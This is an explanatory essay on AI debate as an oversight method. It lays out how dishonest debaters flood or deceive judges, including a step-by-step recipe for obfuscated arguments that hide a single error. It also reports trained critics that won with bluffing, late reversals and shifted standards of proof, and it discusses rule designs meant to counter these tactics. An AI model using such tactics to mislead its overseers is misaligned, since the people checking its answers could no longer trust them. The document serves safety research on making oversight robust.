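American organisers introduced Public Forum debate in 2002 partly to slow speakers down. They wanted ordinary citizens to be able to follow it easily. Each team speaks for a total of 13 minutes, about half as long as in high-school policy debate, and the opening speeches last four minutes instead of eight.

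Shorter speeches alone should not have made much difference, because halving both speeches in the earlier example still leaves two thirds of the assertions unanswered. An audience of non-specialists probably did more to slow debaters down, since a speech too fast to follow is unlikely to persuade them. Fast delivery is still less common in Public Forum than in policy debate, though it has been spreading at the highest level. Public Forum debaters also continued to assert catastrophes in a single sentence, as in Piotrowski's example about data centres and human extinction. In 2016, another American format, Big Questions, went further by explicitly requiring a conversational speed and tone.

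These formats changed the audience, the topics and the length of speeches together, so their history cannot show how much each change contributed. It suggests that debaters will fit more into each minute if the rules limit only speaking time.

In written AI debates, compressing language would be the equivalent of speaking faster. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a cap on tokens rewards a debater for fitting more argument into each one. Training could therefore encourage debaters to use abbreviations and symbols and to leave out connecting words. An AI judge might follow such text better than a person, which would make it harder for people to check the debates.

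OpenAI's debaters already had an official shorthand that loosened the length limit. They could number passages and refer to them later, as in "(3) implies (4) displaces more water than (5)". That sentence is only 45 characters long, but the judge has to look up three other passages to understand it. If each is 80 characters long, the judge reads 240 characters that don't count toward the limit. The rules did guarantee that the numbers pointed to the right text, so debaters could not use the shorthand to misquote each other.

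Compression in training is only a prediction. The critiques that Kenton and colleagues published use ordinary sentences, and the style changes the researchers describe are bold type, capitals and aggressive language. A designer could guard against compression by counting characters after replacing every reference with its full text. Piotrowski's requirement that the judge be able to explain an argument back would also help, because the judge couldn't explain an argument that was too compressed to follow.

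### Paying for another round

A cap treats a debater with a good reason to continue the same as one who is stalling, whereas a penalty for extra rounds lets debaters decide whether continuing is worth it. The penalty Elasky suggested came from Barnes and Christiano, who adopted it to deal with looping. When the rules chose at random which debater decided where the argument went next, a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever he was chosen, so the debate might never reach a point that the judge could decide.

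One proposed solution is "recursion payments". At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If one would, that debater gives up the points and chooses which claim the next round is about. If both would, one is chosen at random to do this.

A penalty for each round works well against repetition. If the penalty is 0.02, a debater who raises the same question 20 times loses 0.4 out of a possible 1 point and gains nothing, since the judge is no closer to accepting his answer. The honest debater takes the penalty only when another round is likely to expose an error. For this to work, the judge must not believe a disputed claim merely because the debate has stopped. Otherwise a dishonest debater could make an unsupported claim, and the opponent would lose points for challenging it.

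Recursion payments charge for rounds, not for the claims within them, so they don't deter a debater from making 20 objections at once. A designer could also charge for each objection. In the earlier example, a critic makes unfounded objections to a correct solution, the judge wrongly upholds each one 5% of the time, and a single success wins the debate. Suppose winning is worth 1 and the critic must decide in advance how many objections to make. The nth objection raises its chance of winning by 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, so the critic adds objections until that increase falls below the charge.

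| Price of each objection | Objections worth making | Critic's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18 | 60% |
| 0.03 | 10 | 40% |
| 0.04 | 5 | 23% |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0% |

Without a penalty for each objection, a critic with room for 20 unfounded objections would make all of them and win 64% of the time. A penalty of 0.02 changes almost nothing. A penalty of 0.06 stops the flood entirely, because it exceeds the expected gain from even the first unfounded objection. At that level, a sound objection is still well worth making if the judge would uphold it half the time, but not if it is so subtle that the judge would uphold it only 4% of the time. The penalty therefore screens out objections that are unlikely to persuade the judge, whether or not they are true.

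A penalty on each objection therefore deters many weak arguments much better than one strong trick. A critic that wins more than half the judge's votes with a single fabricated quotation is penalized for only one objection. The penalty also becomes less effective if training makes each bad argument more persuasive. If the critic learned to make its unfounded objections succeed 10% of the time, then with a penalty of 0.06 per objection it would go back to making five of them and win 41% of debates.

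A penalty large enough to deter low-quality objections would also end long but legitimate disputes if it applied to every round. The dispute over the number of primes below a million takes about 20 rounds to settle. At 0.06 a round, an honest debater who bore the penalty for all of them would lose 1.2, more than the debate is worth. The designer would do better to set a small penalty for rounds and a large one for objections, and to keep a length limit so that debaters cannot pack several objections into one.

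## Can a debater win by arguing about the rules?

A word limit or a penalty for each objection restrains a debater only while the judge applies it. In American policy debate, many judges let the teams argue about whether to apply such rules. Debaters call many arguments about how to conduct or judge the debate "theory". A judge who aims to be a blank slate has no obvious reason to treat these arguments differently from arguments about the topic. A team can therefore lose a debate about trade policy because it failed to answer an argument about the rules.

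### Topicality, conditionality and the kritik

In a topicality argument, one team claims that the other side's case falls outside the question. *Talking At Cross Purposes* (2006), a conference paper on such disputes, gives the American college topic for 2005–06, which was that the US government should substantially increase diplomatic and economic pressure on China over trade, human rights, weapons nonproliferation or Taiwan. If the affirmative team proposes a tariff, the negative team can reply that the topic requires both diplomatic and economic pressure, and that a tariff is only economic. The negative team then has to defend its reading of "and", and explain why the violation should decide the debate. Requiring teams to stay on topic has a fair purpose, because nobody can prepare properly if the other side may talk about anything.

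Conditionality is the negative team's practice of answering the plan with rival proposals, often several, while reserving the right to abandon any of them. On the China topic, it might propose that Japan impose the tariff instead, that Washington consult its allies first, and that Washington lift its existing tariffs. The affirmative answers all three, and the negative keeps whichever received the weakest answer. If each proposal takes 20 seconds to present and 60 to answer, the negative spends 40 seconds on the two it abandons, and the affirmative spends two minutes answering them. The affirmative may complain about this flooding with a rules argument of its own, that presenting several conditional proposals is unfair and the negative should lose for it.

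A kritik (German for "critique") attacks an assumption behind the other side's case, or the framing of the debate. In the main example from *Talking At Cross Purposes*, one team argues that the United States should join the Kyoto Protocol because global warming threatens biodiversity. The other team ignores this and calls the debate a hallucinatory game that distracts people from real activism. The first team protests that this is off topic, and the teams spend the rest of the debate arguing about whether the judge may vote for such an argument. According to the paper, this happened at almost every major national college tournament.

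Other kritiks target language. In Snider's example, a team asks the judge to vote against opponents who used the phrase "third world". Some teams perform poetry or music, then ask the judge to compare the two performances instead of the two policies.

### Why rules arguments reward quantity

A team can make a rules argument in one sentence, and can make many of them on a single topic. On the China topic, the negative could dispute whether the tariff is "substantial", whether it is an "increase", whether it counts as "pressure" and whether it concerns trade. The affirmative has to answer every objection, because any of them could decide the debate. If an objection fails, the team that made it has usually lost only a few seconds of speaking time.

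Debaters also ask the judge to settle these arguments before the main question. They argue that a plan outside the topic should never have been in the debate, so its merits are irrelevant. A strong case then doesn't protect a debater as it usually would. Small errors add up here as they did for unfounded objections to a correct solution. If the judge wrongly upholds each procedural objection 3% of the time, and one is enough to lose, a debater who is certain to win on the main question loses 46% of debates in which the opponent raises 20 objections.

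The drop rule makes this worse, because an objection succeeds automatically if the opponent misses it. A prima facie test would not help much, since a debater can easily attach a reason to a topicality argument.

A judge could reduce the incentive to argue about the rules by removing only the material that breaks them, rather than awarding the debate to the side that complained. If the negative has presented too many conditional proposals, the judge can make it choose one and continue. This would not work for topicality, because that complaint is about the whole plan.

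The argumentation scholars Rowland and Fritch objected in 1989 to letting debaters argue about the rules at all. *Talking At Cross Purposes* quotes their view that "debate about debate" tends to be trivial and distracts from the topic. They also thought that judges need to commit to a standard because they cannot avoid being subjective. The American Debate Association, founded in 1985, took this approach and promoted policy debate under set rules.

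### The case for letting debaters challenge the rules

Snider, who coached debate at the University of Vermont, defends open rules in a forum edited by McGee, *Twenty Years of Gaming* (2003). He compares a decision rule to the accounting system of a game. Comparing the effects of two policies is one such rule, and he thinks debaters should be free to propose others. In his view, this lets debate adapt as its participants and their interests change. But he writes that when a team asks the judge to support its real political project, it is almost always still trying to win.

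In AI debate, the better reason to allow rules arguments is that debaters may find abuses that no rule-writer foresaw. Flexibility for its own sake matters less, because the designer knows what the debate is for. The critic that Lennie Wells and colleagues trained learned to call a solution correct, then call it wrong in the last turn. Given another turn and a judge willing to hear rules arguments, the proposer could have asked the judge to disregard the reversal. Under fixed rules, the trick would keep working until the designers noticed it.

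*Talking At Cross Purposes* argues that debaters can negotiate their norms as they go, and points out that judges still reach decisions. This is weak support for using the same approach in AI debate, where the winner also has to be right. The paper also describes how tournaments let teams rank the judges they would like, while judges publish the kinds of argument they accept. Judges and debaters who agree about the rules therefore tend to end up together, and very few judges work with both camps. Arguing openly about the rules seems to have left the camps further apart.

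### OpenAI's question about the argument as a whole

AI debaters need some way to challenge a framing. Elasky and colleagues found that when critics and judges failed, they had usually either accepted the proposer's way of breaking down the problem or mistaken claims and examples for verification. They suggest the judge write a short comparison of the two sides' framings before ruling, and look for the check that would best distinguish them.

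Barnes and colleagues explain that OpenAI's 2019 rules already let debaters object to an argument's overall structure as well as to its individual claims. Barnes and Christiano later made this a standard part of every argument by adding to each round a "meta-debate" question about which answer that round's claims support.

For example, suppose the debate is about which of two hospitals gives a patient the better chance of survival.

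| Patients who died | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 9 of 900 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Severe cases | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All cases | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) | 81 of 1,000 (8.1%) |

The dishonest debater defends hospital A by saying that each hospital treated 1,000 patients, and that 2.9% died at A and 8.1% at B. All of this is true, so an honest debater who must attack a single claim has nothing to attack. But she can choose the meta-debate question for the next round, and show that B does better with both mild and severe cases and that A looks safer only because it treats fewer severe ones.

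The meta-debate question does not let anyone change how the judge decides. The judge still has to say which answer is better, and the debaters argue about whether the evidence supports it. Each round has only one such question, which leaves little room for flooding. A dishonest debater can use it to insist that an honest argument is misleading, but he then has to explain how, and his opponent can attack that explanation. If the rules include recursion payments, he may also have to give up part of his score to choose that question.

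### What should the judge's instructions be?

In 2020, the researcher Abram Demski started an online discussion about how people should judge AI debates. Demski wanted an instruction that would favour the truth once the debaters were good and give them useful feedback while they were still bad. People had to be able to follow it at both stages.

Demski tested several instructions on a debate about the sum of a long list, with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. As in the example about primes, the debaters are supposed to keep halving the list until the judge can check a sum.

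The simplest instruction is for the judge to choose the answer that seems more likely to be right. But early in training, the judge has no reason to trust either debater's partial sums, so a debater gains little by splitting the list. Later, if the first debater usually tells the truth, the judge may stop taking the second debater's objections seriously. The judge could instead use a drop rule that also applies to refutations, but Demski dismissed this because it rewards whoever speaks last.

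Under a third instruction, the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. If neither does, the judge picks the more likely answer. Demski initially liked this instruction, then imagined how it could fail. The first debater says that the sum is 92 and gives no breakdown. The second says that it is 91, with halves of 50 and 41. The first calls this a lie but will not say where the error is. When the second complains that debaters are supposed to support their claims, the first replies that the rules don't require it, and wins because the judge trusts the first speaker more. The debaters end up arguing about the rules instead of the sum because the instruction doesn't specify who has to explain what.

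Paul Christiano replied that the judge's trust should depend on how much of the debate is left. If there are N + 1 rounds left and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes the debater who made it could have defended it in an N-round debate. With no rounds left, the judge makes a best guess. A debater who justifies an answer beats one who doesn't, so the first debater could no longer win by refusing to give a breakdown.

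Halving a list of 1,024 numbers ten times leaves a single number. If both debaters are competent, an unchallenged total therefore deserves considerable trust with eleven rounds left. With three rounds left, the same total deserves very little trust, because halving the list twice would still leave 256 numbers. Christiano acknowledged that it is an open research question how much a judge can infer in general.

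Demski also worried that debaters who know when the debate will end can save indefensible claims for the last round, and suggested ending debates at random. Christiano answered that a judge with no rounds left should believe only what is evident without further argument. Another participant, Vanessa Kosoy, preferred to let judges give their honest opinion and solve the early training problem separately, for instance by first training the debaters on human debates.

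### "Not sufficient as a proof"

In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic attacked correct solutions as "not sufficient as a proof". The researchers measured solutions by their final answers, so the critic was applying a different standard.

The criticism may even have been true. A solution to a competition problem can reach the right answer while skipping steps that a full proof needs. A judge looking for lies would find none, even though the critic had changed the question from "Is the answer right?" to "Is the proof complete?" Suppose 60% of proposals have the right answer, but only 10% have both the right answer and a complete proof. A judge who adopts the critic's standard would reject 50 of every 60 correct answers.

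Wells's team had asked the judge whether a proposal was "valid", a word that can apply to its answer or its reasoning. They were unsure whether they had defined the judge's options well, and thought that changing the options might reduce the problem.

Kenton and colleagues set the standard in advance, so the judge decided whether the final answer was correct regardless of the reasoning. In their debate about logarithms, the judge rejected a similar demand for a fuller proof. This is one debate, and the two studies used different models, problems and length limits, so the clearer standard may not be why the judge rejected the demand.

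Judging only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound solution. Many tasks, such as designing an experiment, also have no single final answer to check. For those tasks, the designer has to say how complete an argument must be, or the critic can always ask for more.

### Can an honest debater win by naming the tactic?

A debater who cannot answer 48 claims might try telling the judge that the opponent is flooding the debate. If this works, the debater can make that one accusation instead of refuting dozens of claims.

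The closest evidence comes from six online experiments with 1,773 participants, published by Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch in 2019. Participants heard or read a discussion with a science denier, usually about a vaccine and once about climate change. Depending on the version, either nobody replied or an advocate for science gave the facts (a topic rebuttal), exposed the misleading technique (a technique rebuttal), or did both. For instance, when the denier said that people should not have to accept a vaccine unless it was 100% safe, the advocate could describe the vaccine's safety record or point out that the demand was an "impossible expectation", because no medical product can meet that standard.

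Technique rebuttals reduced the denier's effect on both attitudes and intentions by 0.31 standard deviations. Topic rebuttals reduced it by 0.21 for attitudes and 0.33 for intentions. Using both types of rebuttal had no detectable advantage over using one. *How do you argue with a science denial meme* notes that the experiments did not compare different forms of factual reply, such as analogies and plain explanations.

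The result is encouraging for a proposer whose critic demands an unreasonable standard of proof, since "impossible expectations" is the same tactic. It is weaker evidence about flooding. Schmid and Betsch did not vary the number of claims, and their technique rebuttals explained what was wrong with a particular argument. A debater who says "My opponent is making too many arguments" has not explained whether those arguments are right. Participants also reported their own views instead of choosing between two answers.

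More importantly, the advocate in these experiments was always right. Nobody tested what happens when a dishonest speaker falsely accuses an honest one. In AI debate, a dishonest debater could call any long argument a flood, including one that has to be long. Suppose 20% of long cases are floods, and opponents make the accusation against 90% of the floods and 30% of the other long cases. Then 43% of accusations are true. If debaters learn in training to accuse every opponent who makes a long case, the figure falls to 20%, which is the share of floods among all long cases, so the judge learns nothing from an accusation.

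Judges might learn to distrust debaters who make false accusations, as the judge did in Arcadia Alignment's study. But the critic in that study had withdrawn its false objections itself, which a debater trained to win would have no reason to do.

The judge could instead test the accusation. Suppose a debater has made 20 arguments, and the opponent says that most of them are bad. The judge picks three at random, examines each carefully, and upholds the accusation if at least two are flawed. The judge would uphold it 86% of the time if 15 of the 20 arguments were flawed, but less than 2% of the time if only two were. The judge has to examine only three arguments, but must be able to tell whether each one is flawed, perhaps after a short debate about it. The test would miss a flood of true but irrelevant statements unless the judge counted irrelevance as a flaw.

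This fits the recommendation by Elasky and colleagues that critics earn rewards for checks that could prove them wrong, instead of for general disagreement.

### Three ways to settle a dispute about procedure

A designer can fix the rules in advance, let debaters argue about them, or give procedural disputes to someone who does not decide the main question. No experiment described here compares the three, so the arguments for each depend mostly on predictions of how debaters would respond.

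If the rules are fixed and the judge ignores procedural objections, debaters gain nothing by raising them. But a weak judge may not ignore them, as the "not sufficient as a proof" critiques suggest, so it is safer to enforce rules outside the debate where possible. Kenton and colleagues subtracted the penalty for long critiques directly from the critic's reward, so the critic could not talk the judge out of applying it. Debaters will still find abuses the rules don't cover. Designers can read transcripts and revise the rules between training runs, but Wells's team was unsure whether such repairs would produce a robust set of rules or just lead to subtler failures.

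Open rules let a debater who suffers an unforeseen abuse object to it immediately. But they also give both debaters a reason to learn how to win procedural arguments, including bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) suggests a middle option, in which the judge can place burdens on the debaters and either set norms or agree on them with the debaters. The judge might announce a maximum penalty for lies, for example, or require a reply to every claim. This would make it easier to compare norms in experiments. But requiring a reply to every claim would make spreading effective again, and debaters who can negotiate the norms may learn to push for ones that suit a weak case. The judge would avoid the second problem by announcing the norms before seeing the answers.

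Many courts use the third approach when a judge decides what evidence the jury may hear. In an AI debate, a second judge could receive only the objection, the relevant rule and the disputed passage. This judge would remove the passage if it upheld the objection, but could not choose the winner of the debate. The main judge would never see the dispute, so an unfounded accusation could not make an honest debater look suspicious.

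The designer could also limit failed objections, as tennis did when it allowed players three unsuccessful challenges per set. Suppose the second judge wrongly upholds 3% of unfounded objections. A debater who makes 20 unfounded objections has a 46% chance of at least one success. If the debater must stop after two failures, the chance falls to 6%. A successful objection also removes one passage instead of winning the debate.

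Training would also reward debaters for exploiting the procedural judge, and some procedural questions are hard to separate from the main question. In the hospital debate, the dishonest debater could object that figures for mild and severe cases are irrelevant because the question was about patients in general. A procedural judge who agreed would remove the evidence that B is safer. The main judge should therefore decide what is relevant, and the procedural judge should rule on matters that can be checked in the transcript, such as whether a debater misquoted an opponent or spoke out of turn.

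## What if the flood is inside a single argument?

Length limits, burdens of proof and penalties for objections all apply to material the judge can see. A debater who obeys every such rule can still win with a single false argument if it has so many steps that nobody can find the flawed one. Barnes and Christiano reported this "obfuscated arguments problem" in December 2020, when they had rules to deal with evasion, ambiguity and looping but no fix for this.

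An obfuscated argument has a conclusion that both debaters know is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that there is an error somewhere and that any particular step is probably fine. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare this to reviewing code that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure the function has bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either.

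Barnes and colleagues describe how Barnes had already met this problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about how far two pipes squirt water. The honest side argued that without friction both must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to make it seem that one pipe had higher pressure and squirted further. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but only by weighing two large arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

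### A number that nobody could factor

The simplest example in the 2020 report is the question of whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, and nobody had factored it when the report came out.

The honest debater says that the number has smaller factors. She cites a fast test that shows the number is not prime without finding the factors. To support the test, she argues first that a certain lemma is true, and then that the lemma implies the test is always right. The dishonest debater says that the number has no smaller factors. He picks a value X so that a factor is about as likely to lie below X as above it, then claims that there is none below X and none above X.

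At least one of the dishonest debater's claims is false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, she could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version in which he cuts the range into many intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. At most two of those claims are false, so with 1,000 intervals, a random choice has at most a 1 in 500 chance of finding a false one.

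The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, claiming to know that one step is wrong but not which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so his failure to find an error counts for much more than her failure to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano worry about cases where the two arguments look alike.

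### A recipe for hiding one error

Their recipe starts with an answer that the debater has to defend, whether or not it is true.

1. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Check that the sub-claim is substantial enough to support the answer if everyone assumes it, even if it is false.
3. Check that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
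4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Defend both of those statements in the same way, and keep going.

The 50% matters because it keeps the opponent from knowing which part of the argument to attack. If the sub-claim were only 10% likely to be true, she would attack it and usually be right. At 50%, the error is as likely to be in the step from the sub-claim to the answer as in the sub-claim itself. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

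A version in formal logic shows where the error goes. P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q" and is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let F be the false answer. Let A, B and C be statements that each have an even chance of being true, such as "the first coin landed heads" and so on for three coins that neither debater has seen.

The dishonest debater supports F with two claims, A and A ⇒ F. If challenged on A, he offers B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. If challenged on A ⇒ F, he offers C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). After both challenges, the argument ends in four claims, the leaves of the tree. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, whatever the truth values of A, B and C.

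| Case | The false leaf | Why it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | B ⇒ A | B is true and A is false |
| A false, B false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | B ⇒ A is true and A is false |
| A true, C true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | C is true and A ⇒ F is false |
| A true, C false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is true and A ⇒ F is false |

When A is false and B is true, A ⇒ F is true, because an "if" statement with a false premise is true. Both leaves that conclude with A ⇒ F are therefore true as well. B ⇒ A is false, so (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A also has a false premise and is true. The honest debater knows that exactly one leaf is false, but the four cases are equally likely, so the debater can only guess which.

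Splitting every leaf again in the same way doubles the number of leaves, but still only one of them is false. Two rounds of splitting give four leaves, and six give 64. No judge would believe that a coin toss decides whether a tub overflows, so the recipe requires relevant sub-claims that sound honest.

### An argument that obeys the rules

Suppose the dishonest debater has an argument with 64 leaves, one of them false. A recursive debate follows a single path through it, and at each of six splits the honest debater has to guess which half contains the error. On average, she finds it once in 64 tries. Otherwise, the debate ends on a correct step and the judge rules against her. A judge who ignored the debaters and checked one leaf at random would miss the error just as often, 98% of the time. Checking ten different leaves would still miss it 84% of the time.

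Limits on the length and number of claims do not help, because nobody writes out the 64 leaves. The dishonest debater makes only two claims in each of six rounds, 12 in all. OpenAI's 2019 rules allowed up to four claims per round, within 250 characters, so three rounds would be enough to reach 64 leaves.

Rules about unanswered points work against the honest debater. Her opponent provides every detail requested and gives a reason for every step, so he passes the prima facie test. When the judge asks her which step fails, she has no answer. Barnes and colleagues explain that under the 2019 rules, the judge accepted an argument if the other debater could not show a flaw in it.

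Cross-examination doesn't catch the dishonest debater either, because he can commit to one clear meaning for every claim and still not know where the error is. If the rules deduct 0.02 points for each extra round, the honest debater loses 0.12 points over six rounds for a one in 64 chance of winning, which is worth less than 0.02 points, so she does better to stop. A spot check that looks for two flaws among three arguments can't succeed when there is only one flaw.

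### Why not reject every long argument?

An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. The dishonest debater can then say that it must contain an error but that he doesn't know where. A judge who checks individual steps will always find them correct in the honest argument and almost always find them correct in the obfuscated one.

The judge's ordinary mistakes can hide a difference this small. Suppose the judge is wrong about 5% of true steps and 5% of false ones, and rules on one random leaf of a 64-leaf argument. The judge would reject the honest argument 5% of the time and the obfuscated one 6.4% of the time.

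Barnes and Christiano believed they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They published such arguments as trees for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it other than checking every node.

For comparison, they began to draw trees for honest arguments. One had about 30 nodes when it was less than half complete. The two sides barely disagreed about its leaves, with the widest gap between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a leaf to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Another honest tree, about icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf on only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge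 had ruled on one of those nodes, and would have had to restructure that part to cover every force on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

In the 64-leaf example, an opponent who says that one leaf is false but can't say which gives each leaf a 98.4% chance of being true, while the honest debater gives it 100%. If the judge picks the debater whose probability is closer to their own, they must be more than 99.2% sure that a leaf is true to pick the honest debater. A layperson can rarely be that sure of a claim about physics.

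The opponent's suspicion may be reasonable. If an honest debater gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, a 64-step argument has a 47% chance of containing at least one error.

A judge could still reject every argument that might be obfuscated. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said she had always thought that a judge can avoid accepting false answers only by giving up true ones that need long arguments. If both sides need long arguments, rejecting both leaves the debate unsettled, and if the reward is then split, a dishonest debater who would otherwise have lost gains. Researchers have since designed protocols that try to separate obfuscated arguments from sound long ones, a problem that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes as a major obstacle for earlier theory.

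### What debaters with limited computing power can settle

The 2018 PSPACE result depends on debaters having unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real AI systems to have that, but the hope was that they would have shortcuts for searching argument trees far too large to write out.

The debate about counting primes shows what happens without such a shortcut. Barnes and colleagues imagined debaters who know the correct total but can count exactly only within small intervals and must estimate for larger ones. The dishonest debater adds a little to the total and divides the excess between the two halves according to his estimates. The honest debater knows that the total is too high but not which half to challenge. Each guess leaves behind about half of the remaining excess. If the dishonest debater adds eight to the total and the estimates are good, ten splits will usually lead to an interval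 for which his count is correct.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. For instance, if the conclusion of a 64-step argument can be false only when at least 16 steps are false, ten random checks would expose a false conclusion at least 94% of the time.

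In complexity theory, this shrinks the set of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination, to roughly MA. This means debaters can settle a question only if they have enough computing power to write out and check a complete argument for the answer. Such an argument may still be far longer than a person could read, so debate remains useful, but it can't draw out everything an AI system knows.

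Human experts have the same difficulty. A doctor or physicist can often be justifiably 90% sure of an answer, but can much less often write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes gave the example of a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to state how well it worked on each half of the training data and let its opponent dispute either figure. Neither debater would remember the results, so neither could say which figure was wrong.

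### Would an expert notice the trick?

A reader of the 2020 report asked whether the team had shown its physics arguments to other experts. The answer was "Not systematically". The reader also noticed that in the ball puzzle, the honest debater's probabilities matched those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. Such an argument might look odd to a physicist, so the reader suggested debating whether it was obfuscated.

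The judge also has to see that the argument is odd, and the expert may not be able to explain why it is. A physicist may feel that one approach makes a problem messy and another makes it clean, but that feeling comes from having solved many problems rather than from reasons the physicist could list. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look fishy to her because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics. The dishonest debater can also call an honest argument fishy just as easily.

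The objection is stronger as a criticism of the evidence. Barnes said in the same interview that the team had not robustly shown the problem by experiment, but had written a number of these arguments and judged them by eye. In her 2025 comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she said that the recipe may not work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics. They could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that a single error mattered less.

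How much these doubts matter depends on how well an honest debater can guess which leaf is false. The table gives her chance of finding it when only one of 64 is false.

| Chance of choosing the right half at each split | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 94% |

Real understanding of the subject would therefore be enough, but a vague sense of where the trouble lies is not. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* hoped that debaters can spread an error so evenly only in special circumstances, which a judge could learn to recognise. The reply was that weaker cases are probably common, such as when a debater claims to have found the best option but more searching would find a better one. An opponent with more computing power could often expose that, though.

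### Writing out the whole argument first

Another reader suggested that both debaters write a full argument in language the judge can understand before the debate starts. The honest debater would then quote the step in her opponent's argument that is contradictory or unsupported.

With all 64 leaves in front of her, she can check each one instead of choosing a path blindly. This works if she can recognise the false step and the argument is short enough to write down. Twenty more rounds of splitting would turn 64 leaves into about 67 million. The reply accepted the suggestion as close to how debate would probably work in practice, but pointed out that it does not get beyond MA.

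Even a feasible argument could take a lot of work to write. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) consider an AI system that has written a large change to a program. The system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A recursive debate would need to examine only the few pieces in dispute.

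### Why later debates did not show the problem

Later experiments give some reason for optimism. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that Michael and colleagues found debate effective when strong human debaters argued in free text. But it lists obfuscated arguments among the remaining problems.

Free-text debates are a poor place to look for obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano found examples there too, but the evasions that spoiled OpenAI's first debates take less effort than obfuscation. Structured rules remove those evasions and make obfuscation more attractive to debaters. The AI critics trained in 2026 likewise learned harsh language and bluffing, which were enough to win against weak judges, so training put little pressure on them to learn anything harder.

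The later experiments may also have been unable to detect the problem. In the discussion of his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving wrote that the experiments were underpowered in various ways. Barnes wanted studies to test whether debate produces the right answer with very high reliability, instead of whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Suppose debate raises judges' accuracy from 60% to 85%, and obfuscated arguments cause a third of the remaining errors. The study would count as a success, and nobody would learn that obfuscated arguments had led to the wrong answer in one debate in 20.

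Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the opposite view of the early evidence, writing that obfuscation "emerged naturally" and that debaters are likely to use it in some settings. "Naturally" is too strong, because the researchers in those experiments were looking for ways to break their own rules. But training also favors whatever wins, so the experiments are a fair warning about debaters trained under rules that block the easier tricks.

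## Can a protocol be proved to resist flooding?

To prove results about debate, theorists replace the people and AI systems with simpler mathematical objects. They model human judgment as an oracle, which answers questions with yes or no. Its inner workings are hidden, and questions to it should be used sparingly. They model the debaters as programs with limited running time that can predict the oracle's answers but may report them falsely.

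In this model, a good protocol is complete and sound. It is complete if a debater with a true answer can win however the opponent plays, and sound if a false answer loses when the opponent plays well. A proof of both would cover flooding along with every other tactic, because the opponent is free to make 48 assertions or hide one error among thousands of steps.

The oracle is also the reason for having two debaters. Complexity theorists have long known how a single powerful but untrusted system can convince a weak checker of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, but their method requires the checker to have the exact code of the computation, and human judgment has no such code. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorems behind this method are false for computations that consult a black box. Competition between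 two debaters partly makes up for this limitation.

### Checking one step of a complete argument

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge has to do an unreasonable amount of work. Suppose a task, such as drafting a long contract and checking every clause, takes T steps. Alice writes out all T steps. Bob names one step he considers wrong, along with the earlier steps it relies on, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice made a mistake, Bob can find it by redoing the work. If she made none, any step he names will pass.

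The honest debater needs only slightly more time than the task (of order T log T for a task that takes time T) and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't depend on the contract's length, so Alice gains nothing by making it longer.

A second version allows for disagreement between people. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of its methods. She has to state the probability that a randomly chosen person would call the study flawed, say 75%. If Bob challenges this, the judge polls a sample of people and rules against Alice if her figure is too far off.

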